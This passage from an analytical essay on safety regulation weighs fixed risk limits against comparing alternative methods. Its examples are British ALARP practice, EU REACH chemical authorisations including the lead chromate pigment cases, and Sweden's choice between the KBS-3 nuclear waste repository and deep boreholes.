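Opponents can also dispute whether a method meets a fixed standard, and for some hazards nobody can settle the question. Rare failures are especially hard to measure. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that an aircraft meets the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. Engineers can instead calculate the figure from measured component failure rates and assumptions about how those failures combine. For a new kind of hazard, they may have neither good measurements nor trusted assumptions.

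Suppose the limit on a method's probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 a year, and analysts can say only that method B's probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. B could be up to ten times safer than the limit requires or up to ten times more dangerous than it allows. If the analysts think the true figure is as likely to be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, B has a one in two chance of meeting the limit.

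Asking for a single best estimate does not help much, because an applicant could honestly report either the median or the mean. If probability is spread evenly across those tenfold steps, B's median risk is 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit. Its mean is about 2.2 in 10,000, more than twice the limit, because the dangerous end of the range raises the average. If the regulator requires the worst case to meet the limit, B fails, and so does any equally uncertain method unless its median is no more than a tenth of the limit. If the regulator accepts the best case, it may approve a method whose risk is ten times the limit.

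Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for decisions to rest on risk limits alone. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which is easier when honest estimates vary widely.

Supporters of comparison reply that people can often rank two methods without knowing how dangerous either is. Suppose that barrier B fails in 1% of attacks and an older barrier, A, fails in 10%. The only uncertainty is how often attacks happen, which could be once in ten years or once in a thousand. B's yearly probability of failure is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and A's is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The ranges overlap, but A is ten times as likely to fail as B at every rate of attack. The regulator can therefore conclude that nobody should use A instead of B, even though it cannot tell whether B meets the fixed standard.

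This works only because both methods depend on the same unknown. If the two ranges had unrelated causes, A could be anything from a thousand times more dangerous than B to ten times safer, and B would have about a one in eight chance of being the worse choice. The 1% and 10% figures also have to hold in real use. A comparison under test conditions that suit one barrier may rank the methods wrongly.

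Even a correct ranking may not justify approving B, because its risk may still be ten times the limit. Similarly, Gottlieb pointed out that if a trial finds no difference between two drugs, both may be "equally ineffective", and the trial's own data cannot rule this out. Standards can also slip over a series of comparisons. If each new method is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the one it replaces, the seventh replacement can be nearly twice as risky as the original method, even though every replacement passed.

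Comparing B with the zero alternative, not going ahead, usually doesn't solve this problem, because the regulator still has to consider the absolute risk. The rate of attack affects A and B equally, so the regulator can rank them without knowing it. But to decide whether B is worth using at all, the regulator has to weigh B's expected harm, which depends on that rate, against benefits that don't. This requires some estimate of the harm and some view of how much is too much. The exception is when the hazard already exists. If refusing B means living with A, knowing that B is safer may be enough.

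Regulators and courts that normally apply fixed standards sometimes consider alternatives. In English planning law, alternatives become relevant when there are clear objections to a proposal. Estates Gazette's *Langley Park School for Girls v Bromley London Borough Council* explains that this is especially so if the developer claims the scheme is needed, since another scheme might meet the need without the harm. O'Grady's *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* reports a "wholly exceptional" case in which the minister had to assess the merits of other tunnel options for a road scheme at Stonehenge.

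The FDA also makes exceptions. It considers it essential that a new treatment be as effective as the approved ones if the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm, or is contagious and dangerous to others. A new heart attack drug might work better than a placebo but less well than the older drug, and a patient who took it could die when the older drug would have saved them.

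## The case for requiring a comparison only where no fixed standard settles the matter

The middle position turns exceptions like the FDA's into a general rule that an applicant has to compare alternatives only if no reliable fixed standard exists for the hazard. British safety law and European chemicals law both roughly follow this pattern, although they differ on when a comparison is required and how much force it has.

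### When good practice runs out

The ALARP duty rests on Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes from a 1949 court ruling, Edwards v National Coal Board, quoted in *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator. Under the ruling, an employer who refuses a safety measure must prove a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it.

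Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses this duty alongside three bands of risk, described in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. "Unacceptable" risks, the top band, would be too high even for people in very dangerous jobs such as mining and offshore fishing. "Broadly acceptable" risks are comparable to those of crossing the road or taking a train. "Tolerable" risks fall between these bands, and society puts up with them in return for some benefit.

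The legal duty behind ALARP applies in all three bands, though people often describe it as applying only in the middle one. The bands mainly determine how hard ONR presses for improvements. It expects urgent action on an unacceptable risk, and usually asks for nothing more once a risk is broadly acceptable. A plant can therefore meet ONR's numerical targets while its operator breaks the law by failing to make a cheap improvement. An operator can also do everything reasonably practicable and be left with an unacceptable risk. If this happens at an ageing plant, ONR expects the operator to shut it down unless there is no safer alternative.

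Taken literally, the duty would require every operator to search for improvements to everything. ONR avoids this by accepting "relevant good practice", meaning controls that usually reduce a familiar risk far enough. It tells inspectors that they should not normally ask for best practice. An operator that adopts the recognised practice for a well-understood hazard doesn't need a detailed analysis. It can use a different approach if it shows that the result is at least as safe. Good practice has no legal status of its own, but it functions as a fixed standard for everyday hazards.

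ONR expects a comparison mainly where good practice is not enough to settle the choice: for novel or complex risks, during the design of major projects, and wherever no recognised practice applies. Engineers call this "optioneering". The operator has to document every option it considered, including partial measures and combinations, and justify both its criteria and its choice, which should be the safest option that is reasonably practicable. ONR expects more thorough work where the risk is higher.

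The American nuclear regulator similarly requires reactor designers to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives for limiting severe accidents, and to give reasons for leaving any out, according to a reactor design document published by EDF Energy.

This arrangement saves a lot of work, since applicants don't have to compare alternatives to something like a standard fire door. It also lets later applicants reuse an earlier comparison. ONR accepts that a company building a second reactor to the same design can generally rely on the arguments it made for the first, provided the risks are low and the company accounts for new experience and differences between the sites.

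The drawback is that nobody who follows accepted practice has a reason to develop something safer. ONR reviews what counts as good practice as knowledge and technology change, and it expects operators of old plants to compare them with modern practice. But this helps only after somebody else has developed a better method.

### How the list of options decides the result

Suppose a plant's expected harm is valued at £1m a year, and the regulator treats the cost of a measure as grossly disproportionate if it is more than ten times the value of the harm prevented. Both figures are illustrative.

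Option X would halve the harm for £3m a year. It would prevent £0.5m of harm, so the operator must pay up to 10 × £0.5m = £5m for it. X costs less, so the operator must adopt it. Option Y would cut the harm by 60% for £9m a year. The limit for Y is 10 × £0.6m = £6m, so the operator may refuse it.

Now suppose the operator lists only Y. It can reject Y with a correct calculation and leave the plant as it is, but the plant would then go on causing £0.5m of harm a year that X would have prevented.

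Another omission is harder to spot. Suppose option Z would cut the harm by a quarter for £1m a year. An operator that lists only Y and Z will reject Y, adopt Z and appear conscientious. But moving from Z to X would prevent another £0.25m of harm for another £2m. The extra cost is eight times the extra harm prevented, which is still below the limit of ten, so the operator should have adopted X.

ONR's instructions make both omissions less likely. ONR tells inspectors to look for a comparison that begins with the safest option. An operator that starts with the existing plant and adds improvements may stop at Z, whereas one that starts with Y has to justify each step down and should reach X before Z. The instruction to consider partial measures also helps, because X may be a cheaper, incomplete version of Y. Neither instruction helps if nobody has thought of X, so much depends on whether the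 inspector has seen it elsewhere.

A short list can also hurt the operator. If the limit were 20 instead of 10, the operator would have to pay up to £12m for Y, so with only Y on the list it would have to spend the £9m. X would provide five-sixths of the benefit for £3m. If X were also on the list, the operator could refuse to spend the other £6m, because it would prevent only £0.1m more harm. That is 60 times the benefit, which is above the limit.

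No court or statute has set the factor. ONR's guide repeats figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he proposed about two when the risk is low and around ten when it is higher. Option X costs six times the harm it prevents, so on Locke's figures the operator would have to adopt it to protect the public from a high risk, but not to protect workers.

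The operator also supplies the costs, and it can overstate them. If fitting X meant extending a planned shutdown by a week, ONR would let the operator count the income lost in that extra week but not the income lost during the whole shutdown. If the operator added just over £2m that it would have lost anyway, X would exceed its £5m ceiling. ONR does not accept inability to pay as an excuse. Operators should also count any new danger that a measure creates. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major industrial hazards, has them subtract from the measure's benefits any risk it transfers to other people.

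The calculation also needs an estimate of the total harm. If the plant's expected harm could be anything from £0.1m to £10m a year, X costs anywhere from 0.6 to 60 times the harm it prevents. It could be clearly worth buying or a waste of money, and listing more options won't settle which. As with the two barriers in the earlier example, the operator can still rank measures of similar cost, but neither the operator nor the regulator can calculate how much the operator should spend.

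ONR reduces its dependence on such figures by treating the test as mainly qualitative. Inspectors ask what more the operator could do and why it should not do it. They do not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the whole argument, and an operator cannot use one to reject good practice unless it proposes an alternative that is at least as good. This leaves more to the inspector's judgement, which is probably unavoidable when the figures are poor, but it makes the outcome harder to predict.

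### The dispute over how much safety to buy

British ministers think the nuclear industry has become too cautious in applying ALARP. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), they complained that safety cases have become "excessively detailed" and serve mainly to satisfy regulators. For example, they said that ONR's target for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit. The target is 0.02 millisieverts, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government wants more reactors built quickly, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. Even if ministers are right, a fixed numerical target can lead to such upgrades without any comparison of alternatives.

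Some lawyers want to change the gross disproportion test itself. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) cites a 2011 judgment in which the UK's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, chaired by the economist John Fingleton, recommended that the legal test should instead be what is proportionate to the level of risk. Nail's firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed a test that he describes as substantively the same.

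If "proportionate" came to mean that a measure should cost no more than the harm it prevents, the operator in the example could refuse X, Y and Z. The list would still matter, because a measure that halved the harm for £0.4m would pass even this test, but it would be considered only if someone had listed it.

In March 2026 the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, consult by the summer and settle any changes by the end of the year. An expert panel was to clarify the risk bands by June. The Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, and found that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). ONR is also revising the principles that its inspectors use to assess safety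 cases, and the final version is expected in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a comparable duty for chemical plants in 2017, repealed it in 2019 and adopted a similar one in 2024. The 2024 rule required oil refineries and chemical manufacturers with particularly hazardous processes to analyse safer technologies and alternatives. Some of them, including plants with a recent accident, also had to assess which options were practicable and put at least one safeguard in place. In March 2025, under a new administration, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule. Companies had until May 2027 to complete their first analyses, so the rule offers little evidence on whether such a duty works.

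### Two routes through EU chemicals law

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, toxicology determines when the outcome should depend on the alternatives. Once a hazardous substance is on the EU's authorisation list, companies need permission to keep using it after a set date. The European Commission decides whether to grant permission, and it has two different tests for doing so.

Article 60(2) sets a fixed standard. For many poisons, toxicologists can identify a dose below which they expect no harm. If a company shows that it keeps exposure below that level, the risk counts as adequately controlled and the Commission must grant the authorisation, even if a safer substitute is on sale. The company must still submit an analysis of alternatives, and a plan for switching if it finds a suitable one, but on this route that duty is only procedural.

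Some substances have no known safe dose, including many that cause cancer. Others persist in the environment and build up in living things, so today's low exposure is a poor guide to the eventual harm. Under the regulation, a company cannot use the first route for these substances. It must instead show, under Article 60(4), that the benefits of using the substance outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists, so the comparison of alternatives can block its application.

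This regime is closer than the other to the middle position. It also has an important advantage over letting applicants choose the test, because the properties of the substance determine which test applies, so a company cannot avoid the harder test by declaring its own standard good enough.

Like any pass mark, the first half of this test can let through the worse of two products. Suppose a solvent brings benefits of €10m a year and causes €2m of harm. It passes easily, although a substitute with benefits of €9m and harm of €0.1m would leave society €0.9m a year better off.

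However, refusing the solvent whenever a safer substitute exists would sometimes be a mistake. If the substitute worked so badly that its benefits were only €5m, switching would make society €3.1m worse off. Article 60(5) deals with this by having the Commission consider whether the alternative is technically and economically feasible for the applicant and whether switching would reduce the overall risk.

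Overall risk is also hard to judge when one of the two chemicals is new to the market. Carlos de Prada, a Spanish campaigner against toxic substances, told El Español (*Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos*, 2026) that when the authorities restrict a substance, a chemically similar and less studied one may take its place. The substitute may have few known hazards only because it has been studied less.

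### The lead pigments

The best-known test of the second route concerned two pigments, one yellow and one red, containing lead chromates. ChemSec's *The Swedish government sued the EU Commission and won* describes the compounds as carcinogenic and harmful to reproduction. According to vLex's *Judgment of the Court of 25 February 2021, Commission v Sweden* (2021), DCC Maastricht, owned by the Canadian manufacturer Dominion Colour Corporation, applied on 19 November 2013 for authorisation to sell the pigments.

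An application of this kind goes first to the European Chemicals Agency, where one expert committee assesses the risk and another, known as SEAC, assesses the economic case and the alternatives. The agency invites information about substitutes from outsiders, including competitors that sell them. The Commission then decides. It granted the authorisation on 7 September 2016 (the date given in the appeal judgment on BAILII, a free legal database), almost three years after the application was made.

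Sweden challenged the decision. ChemSec, a Swedish organisation that campaigns for safer chemicals, points out that Swedish companies had not used these pigments for 30 years and that many paint makers said publicly that they used safer ingredients. On 7 March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation (case T-837/16). The chemicals agency, ECHA, lists the ground as an error of law in examining the alternatives. The Commission had tried to limit the harm by allowing customers to use the pigments only where they really needed the performance. The judges took this condition as a sign that the Commission had not finished examining the alternatives itself and had in effect left that to the customers.

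The Commission appealed and lost in case C-389/19 P. The court found that the Commission had failed in its duty to verify that no alternatives were available for the various uses, according to VATupdate's *ECJ has dismissed the Commission’s appeal in the lead chromate pigments case* (2021). The company must prove that there are none, as a ChemSec article reposted in Chemycal's *The Swedish Government sued the EU Commission* explains. In *Lead chromate and SEAC the changes required*, the environmental law group ClientEarth reads the appeal ruling as requiring refusal if more than negligible uncertainty remains in the analysis of alternatives.

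That burden of proof gives an applicant a reason to investigate its rivals' products properly, because every significant gap in the comparison counts against the application. If the regulator instead treated every gap as a sign that no alternative exists, the applicant would do best by not looking for one. But a strict version of the burden could block a good application, because it is hard to prove that nobody anywhere has a workable substitute.

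The General Court allowed a company that cannot switch at once to seek authorisation with a plan for switching. This applies when a substitute is suitable in general, because it is safer and other companies can use it, but the applicant lacks the equipment or money to adopt it. ECHA expects the plan to list the necessary actions, their timing and the uncertainties, and it may include research to make the substitute workable. The authorisation also has a review date, before which the holder must update its analysis of alternatives if it wants to continue. This gives the holder a reason to finish switching, provided the Commission is prepared to refuse an extension to a company that has made no progress.

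A strict test can also reward companies that develop safer products. In the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), the agency's Anne-Marie Vass said that it should pay to be ahead in replacing hazardous substances. A paint maker that spends money on a safer pigment may be undercut by a cheaper rival if both products only have to pass a fixed standard. Article 60(4) can protect that investment, because the safer pigment can be the reason for taking the rival's product off the market.

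### How far to trust an applicant's comparison

Counting how often applicants conclude that no suitable alternative exists would reveal very little about their bias. Suppose that 100 companies use a substance. Eighty find a good substitute, switch to it and never apply. The other 20 apply, and nearly all report that they have no suitable alternative, because an application that said otherwise would probably fail. They would report this whether all 20 were right or all 20 were wrong. A high approval rate would be just as hard to interpret, since the companies with the weakest cases may not have applied.

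Better evidence comes from companies that already do without the substance. Frida Hök of ChemSec, quoted in IPEN's *EU court closes door unjustified use dangerous chemicals*, said the authorities had been "extremely permissive". She said they assumed that a company with a suitable alternative would not apply, which had often proved untrue. ClientEarth also claims that the Commission authorised substances many times even though suitable alternatives were on the market.

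Both groups campaign for tighter rules, and the paint makers who vouched for the substitutes stood to gain if a rival lost. The court judgments are more reliable evidence, but the judges found only that the Commission had approved the application without properly checking. They did not have to decide whether a good substitute existed for every use of the pigments, or whether the company had misled anyone. So the case is strong evidence that a regulator may accept an applicant's comparison too readily, and weaker evidence that applicants distort their comparisons.

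The case also shows who catches the mistake. Several environmental groups asked the Commission to reconsider, and ClientEarth's *Media reaction* (2021) recounts that they went to court when the Commission refused. A national government with its own chemicals agency also went to court. The paint makers could point to products they were already selling. Dominion Colour had held its authorisation for two and a half years when the General Court annulled it, and the appeal ended more than seven years after the application. If nobody sells the alternative and no government has tried it, an applicant's claim that it won't work may go unchallenged.

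### From applications to a general restriction

On 20 April 2023, the Court of Justice annulled another authorisation, this time at the request of the European Parliament. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide* reports that the ruling, in case C-144/21, concerned certain uses of chromium trioxide that the Commission had authorised at the end of 2020. Manufacturers use this chemical to put hard or shiny coatings on metal, and it can cause cancer.

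REACH, including its rules on alternatives, remains fully in force after a long attempt to reform it. The Commission's own scrutiny board gave a negative opinion on the reform's impact assessment in September 2025, and El Español reports that the Commission decided in April 2026 not to propose new legislation for the time being. The National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* notes that smaller technical changes to the regulation's annexes are still possible.

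Applications for authorisation keep arriving. At its June 2026 meeting, SEAC adopted one opinion and six draft opinions on authorisations and began discussing seven more applications, according to Průmyslová ekologie's *Jaké byly závěry z červnového zasedání výboru SEAC*. At the same meeting, SEAC adopted a draft opinion on a proposal to restrict hexavalent chromium compounds, which include chromium trioxide. The chemicals agency had prepared the proposal at the Commission's request.

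A restriction bans or limits a use for everyone, instead of requiring each company to ask permission. The agency's proposal for chromium would ban the compounds except in certain categories of use, where companies would have to keep workers' exposure and emissions below set limits. The agency would examine the alternatives once, while drafting the restriction, and companies in the permitted categories would then only have to meet the limits. This is much cheaper than having hundreds of metal-plating firms with similar processes each prepare a comparison, and no firm can improve its chances by leaving a rival process out of its application. But a firm that later develops a safer coating can no longer use a competitor's application to argue against the old process, and has to persuade the authorities to reopen the restriction.

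## Whether comparison changes the method chosen: nuclear waste

In 1983 Sweden's nuclear industry presented a design for burying its spent fuel. Over the next three decades it compared the design with several alternatives, partly because the government told it to, and kept the original design each time. It began building in January 2025. The 1983 design may have prevailed because it was the best, or because the company that wanted to build it also wrote the comparisons.

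### How the two main methods work

The 1983 design, KBS-3, relies mainly on its canisters. SKB, the reactor owners' waste company, plans to seal about 12,000 tonnes of waste in 6,000 of them, each with a cast-iron insert inside a copper shell 50 mm thick. Workers will lower the canisters into holes in the floors of tunnels about 470 metres underground at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. They will pack each one in bentonite, a clay that swells as it absorbs water. The clay keeps water from flowing past the copper, and if a canister leaks, the clay and the rock slow the escape of radioactive material. SKB expects to close the repository about 70 years after construction starts.

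The copper has to last because groundwater at that depth still moves and eventually reaches the surface. Deep boreholes, the main rival, would put the waste where the water is nearly still. The operator would drill about 45 holes, each some four kilometres deep, stack about 300 canisters in the lower half of each hole and seal the upper half. The pressure there seems to squeeze most fractures shut. The water is also very salty, which makes it denser than fresh water, so it tends to stay at the bottom. Gunnar Jacks, a professor of water resources, said that the groundwater is saltier than the sea even at 1,000 metres. His remarks are in *Deep boreholes* (2007), the record of a two-day hearing that the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste (KASAM) held in March 2007.

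If the deep water stays in place for hundreds of thousands of years, the waste will not reach the surface even if the canister rusts through. But nobody can inspect the rock around a canister three kilometres down, and a canister that jams or breaks on the way may be impossible to recover. In a KBS-3 tunnel, engineers can inspect the rock, reject a bad position and pull out a faulty canister. However, the water there moves, so the method relies on the metal and clay to contain the waste.

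### What the law required

Under the Nuclear Activities Act of 1984, SKB must submit a research programme every three years. The regulator sends it out for comment, reviews it and passes it to the government, which can tell SKB what to study next. The duty to give an account of alternatives in the licence application itself comes from the Environmental Code, in force since 1999, not from the Act.

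The research programmes gave the government a regular chance to ask about other methods while SKB could still change its plans. Most applicants are asked about alternatives only once, after they have finished the design.

In principle, the requirement to use the best available technique meant that the comparison could change the method chosen. At the 2007 hearing, Björn Dverstorp of the radiation protection authority (SSI) said that SKB should propose an alternative if it protected people significantly better. SKB could still propose the less protective method if it met the risk limit and SKB gave a convincing reason. The government would then have to accept or reject that reason.

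But a technique was "available" only if industry could already use it, which, according to the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, excluded anything still at the experimental stage. Boreholes were experimental, and SKB was the organisation with the duty and the money to develop ways of disposing of the fuel. By not developing boreholes, SKB also kept them from qualifying as available. The council thought the Act might oblige SKB to develop a new technique, but only if the best existing one was not good enough.

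### The 1992 ranking

SKB compared four designs in a project called PASS. It planned to rank them separately on technology, long-term safety and cost, and then combine the rankings. Two of the designs were KBS-3 and deep boreholes. The other two would lay the canisters end to end in horizontal tunnels, about 250 metres long in one design and 4.5 kilometres long in the other.

*Project on Alternative Systems Study* (Olsson and Sandstedt, 1992) describes the technology ranking, which used the Analytic Hierarchy Process. This method breaks one large judgement into many small ones. The expert starts with a tree that has the goal at the top, criteria below it and the options at the bottom, then compares two items at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is overwhelmingly more important). If A scores 3 against B, B automatically scores 1/3 against A. Software turns these scores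 into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose an expert considers safe operation three times as important as easy construction. Operation gets a weight of 0.75 and construction 0.25. If design X beats design Y by 4 to 1 on operation and loses by 1 to 4 on construction, X's score is:

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

Y gets the remaining 0.35. The method also checks for contradictions. An expert who rates A three times as good as B and five times as good as C has implied that B is somewhat better than C. If he then rates C three times as good as B, his inconsistency is about a quarter of what random answers would produce, and the usual limit is a tenth. (Olsson and Sandstedt use these very numbers to illustrate the method, so their sample table would fail the check.)

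Six experts filled in the forms by post. All six put KBS-3 first (average score 0.39), the shorter tunnels second (0.27), the long tunnels third (0.19) and boreholes last (0.15). The result looks solid because they agreed on this order despite disagreeing widely about which criteria mattered, especially how much weight to give to people breaking into the repository after closure. Olsson and Sandstedt removed the break-in criterion, then technical feasibility as well, and the order of the averages stayed the same.

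The panel was less impressive, because four of its six members had connections to SKB and two to TVO, a Finnish nuclear company. One member had helped to design all four concepts, another had run SKB's technical development of them before retiring, and a third, Claes Thegerström, was SKB's director of public affairs and siting. Fifteen years later, Thegerström defended KBS-3 for SKB at the council's hearing.

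Olsson and Sandstedt knew that people who had worked with SKB for years might think alike, so they tested for this. They measured how far each expert's judgements were from the group's average and checked whether any experts tended to differ from it in the same direction. They found no strong positive correlations and concluded that the experts had judged independently. But this test cannot detect a bias that all six share. If everyone overrates KBS-3 by the same amount, the average rises by that amount too, and nobody's distance from it changes.

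One expert's ranking originally differed from the others'. He had read a criterion differently, and when he changed his answer after a group meeting, his ranking matched theirs. SKB had planned to repeat the exercise with a larger panel, but dropped the plan because the result was so clear.

The criteria also favoured designs that had been studied for longer. Technical maturity appeared four times in the tree, and KBS-3 had been under continuous study for ten years. Potential for future development appeared just as often, so the experts could give credit to younger designs, and they thought the two tunnel designs needed only time and money to catch up. They were much more pessimistic about boreholes, which would require novel drilling and a series of unproven steps to place the canisters. The best argument for boreholes was that the water deep underground is still, but weighing it was not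 this panel's task because long-term safety was ranked separately.

### The government asks about boreholes

After reviewing SKB's 1998 research programme, the government told the company on 24 January 2000 to explain what would happen if Sweden built no repository. SKB also had to describe the research needed to compare boreholes with KBS-3 on similar grounds, but it did not have to carry out that research.

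SKB answered in December. It described longer interim storage as the zero alternative. It estimated that the borehole method would take 30 years of work and cost about SEK 4 billion, roughly the cost of developing KBS-3, and saw no sign that the result would be safer or cheaper.

The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (2001), then the nuclear safety regulator, sent SKB's account to sixty organisations, and forty-five replied. Several universities and technical agencies supported KBS-3. The Swedish Society for the Conservation of Nature thought that SKB had not studied the choice of method well enough to start investigating sites, and wanted an independent body to take over. SOS-Tierp, a local group, accused SKB of consistently undervaluing the alternatives so that only KBS-3 would be left. The municipality of Oskarshamn, a possible host, asked for a clear verdict on KBS-3 but wanted research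 on other methods to continue in parallel.

The Inspectorate concluded that boreholes were "not a realistic alternative". Nobody had settled on a canister material or a drilling fluid, and the heat, pressure and water chemistry were harder to deal with. It was also uncertain whether anyone could place canisters accurately at that depth or get them back. The Inspectorate thought the estimate of SEK 4 billion was too low. It also saw little point in asking SKB for a complete safety assessment of boreholes, because nobody could do one to the standard of KBS-3 until the whole research programme was finished.

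Each step of this argument is reasonable. It would be wasteful to spend SEK 4 billion on a method that will probably fail, and nobody can fully assess a repository whose canister has no agreed material. But together, the steps meant that boreholes could not attract research money without better evidence of safety, and researchers needed that money to produce the evidence.

Sweden's two regulators disagreed about whether the comparison was complete. SSI agreed with the Inspectorate that KBS-3 was the most suitable method, but it was more open to boreholes. It thought they could be a realistic alternative, and that SKB might have to assess their safety by the time it applied for permission.

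On 1 November 2001 the government accepted KBS-3 as the basis for planning the site investigations, but said it could give final approval to a method only when it decided on the applications. SKB then spent years drilling and measuring at sites chosen with KBS-3 in mind, and each year of this work made it more expensive to change the method.

### Did SKB study only one method seriously?

By 2007 the environmental movement had its own research office, the Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review (MKG). It argued that the industry had not studied boreholes well enough for anyone to choose between them and KBS-3, and it favoured neither method itself. At the hearing, MKG's Johan Swahn asked for an independent study of how much a proper investigation would cost and how long it would take. He complained that the groups' questions went unanswered because the company that wanted the permit also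 decided what to include in the environmental statement.

SKB replied that it had been studying other methods for over twenty years and publishing the results. Thegerström defended the arrangement, arguing that a company that will be held responsible for a repository should propose a method it believes in, and that others should then examine the proposal. If critics could dictate the research, he said, SKB could later blame them for the outcome. His colleagues added that more research would not fix the main weaknesses of boreholes, because nobody would ever be able to check the rock and canisters at such depths as thoroughly as in a tunnel.

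The groups' best evidence concerned the canister. SKB called boreholes a single-barrier method because the hot, salty water would soon destroy the canisters and leave only the rock. Dverstorp pointed out that SKB was assuming iron canisters for the boreholes and much longer-lasting copper ones for KBS-3. The PASS study had assumed titanium canisters for the boreholes. Dverstorp also thought the expected temperature and salinity in the boreholes were within the limits SKB had set for the clay in its own repository. SKB's Saida Lâarouchi Engström acknowledged that the company had not analysed in depth how long canisters would last in a borehole. SKB may still have been right that boreholes offered only a single barrier, but it had not done the analysis needed to show this.

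The two sides also gave costs for different things. SKB's figure of SEK 4 billion was for bringing boreholes up to the level of KBS-3. Leif Bjelm, a professor of engineering geology, said that studying whether the holes could be drilled would cost only 3 to 4 million dollars, but his figure left out the rock, the water and the placing of the canisters. A very uncertain estimate put the cost of a single hole at around SEK 100 million.

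Jacks suggested how to use it. If the water at the bottom of the hole had been there for only 10,000 years, there would be no reason to continue. At 100,000 years the method would be somewhat interesting, and at a million years it would definitely be worth drilling more holes. Suppose that the first hole had a one in five chance of finding water old enough to justify the rest of the programme. The expected cost, in millions of kronor, would be:

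100 + 0.2 × 3,900 = 880

That is less than a quarter of SKB's figure, because four times out of five the work would stop after the first hole. The real saving would probably be smaller. Kristina Glimelius, a member of the council, doubted that one hole could show the extent of the salty layer, and an SKB scientist thought it would take decades to understand such deep water. Thegerström said SKB had no plans to drill such a hole but would like somebody to do it.

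Nobody else had an obvious reason to. The Inspectorate's Öivind Toverud said that the national fund for nuclear waste had set aside no money for other methods, so electricity customers or the state would have to pay. Dverstorp said that the regulators could tell SKB what they expected in the application and warn it if the material seemed inadequate, but that making it develop new drilling technology would be going too far. SKB therefore had to compare the alternatives, but largely using facts that were already available.

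More drilling would not have settled all of the dispute. SKB wanted to be able to retrieve a faulty canister during operation. MKG worried more that someone in the distant future might dig up the fuel to make weapons, which made an inaccessible repository attractive. MILKAS, another environmental organisation, wanted the waste to stay easier to retrieve than it would be in KBS-3, in case a later generation found a better solution. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste concluded that the participants often presented disagreements about values as disagreements about facts. A comparison can make such preferences visible, but SKB, the two regulators and the two environmental organisations could still rank the methods differently after reading it.

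### The court and the canister

In 2010 SKB completed the comparison for its licence application. It wrote that boreholes would give better protection against people who might try to reach the fuel, but that KBS-3 was preferable in every other important respect. The company acknowledged that knowledge of the two methods differed greatly. It had carried out complete safety assessments of KBS-3 but not of the alternatives. It applied for permission in 2011 and updated the comparison in 2014 without changing its choice.

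The Land and Environment Court (2018) gave the government its opinion on 23 January, after hearings in Nacka and the two municipalities that would host the facilities. It disagreed with the environmental groups about SKB's account of alternative sites, methods and materials, which it found "sufficient", and said that the environmental impact assessment could be approved.

But the judges were not convinced that KBS-3 itself was safe. They listed five uncertainties about the canister. Copper might corrode even in water without oxygen. Sulphide in the groundwater might cause pits in the metal, or cracks where it was under stress. Hydrogen might make the canister brittle, and radiation from the fuel might worsen the pitting, cracking and brittleness. SKB's safety analysis had left most of this out.

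SKB's calculations put the risk well below the legal limit, which left some room for doubt, and the court accepted the smaller uncertainties about the clay and the rock. But the doubts about the canister were too serious for the court to conclude that the repository met the limit. The court also refused to count research that SKB might do after the government's decision. The repository would be permissible only if SKB produced the missing evidence.

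The fixed risk limit therefore caused SKB much more trouble than the duty to compare. SKB could meet the duty to compare by describing boreholes and explaining its objections to them, but to meet the risk limit it had to show that its own canister would last.

On the same day, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, which had replaced the two older regulators in 2008, recommended approval under the Nuclear Activities Act. It thought SKB had the capacity to meet the safety requirements and could resolve the remaining questions at later stages of licensing. Much of the authority's disagreement with the court was about when SKB had to provide proof, since the court considered only what SKB had shown by the time of the decision.

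SKB submitted more evidence about the canister in 2019. The municipality of Östhammar, where Forsmark lies, voted in favour of the repository in 2020, and the government approved it on 27 January 2022. The court issued the environmental permit, with conditions, in October 2024. MKG appealed, again over the corrosion of copper, but SKB started construction in January 2025. It expects to bury the first canisters in the late 2030s.

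### What the duty changed

The duty to compare did not change the method. KBS-3 came first and boreholes last in the 1992 technology ranking, and SKB preferred KBS-3 to boreholes for similar reasons in 2010. The comparisons did influence SKB's thinking about variants of KBS-3. SKB took the idea of laying canisters on their sides, which requires digging out less rock, from the long-tunnel design and applied it to shorter tunnels, from which a damaged canister is easier to recover. SKB's licence application still placed the canisters upright.

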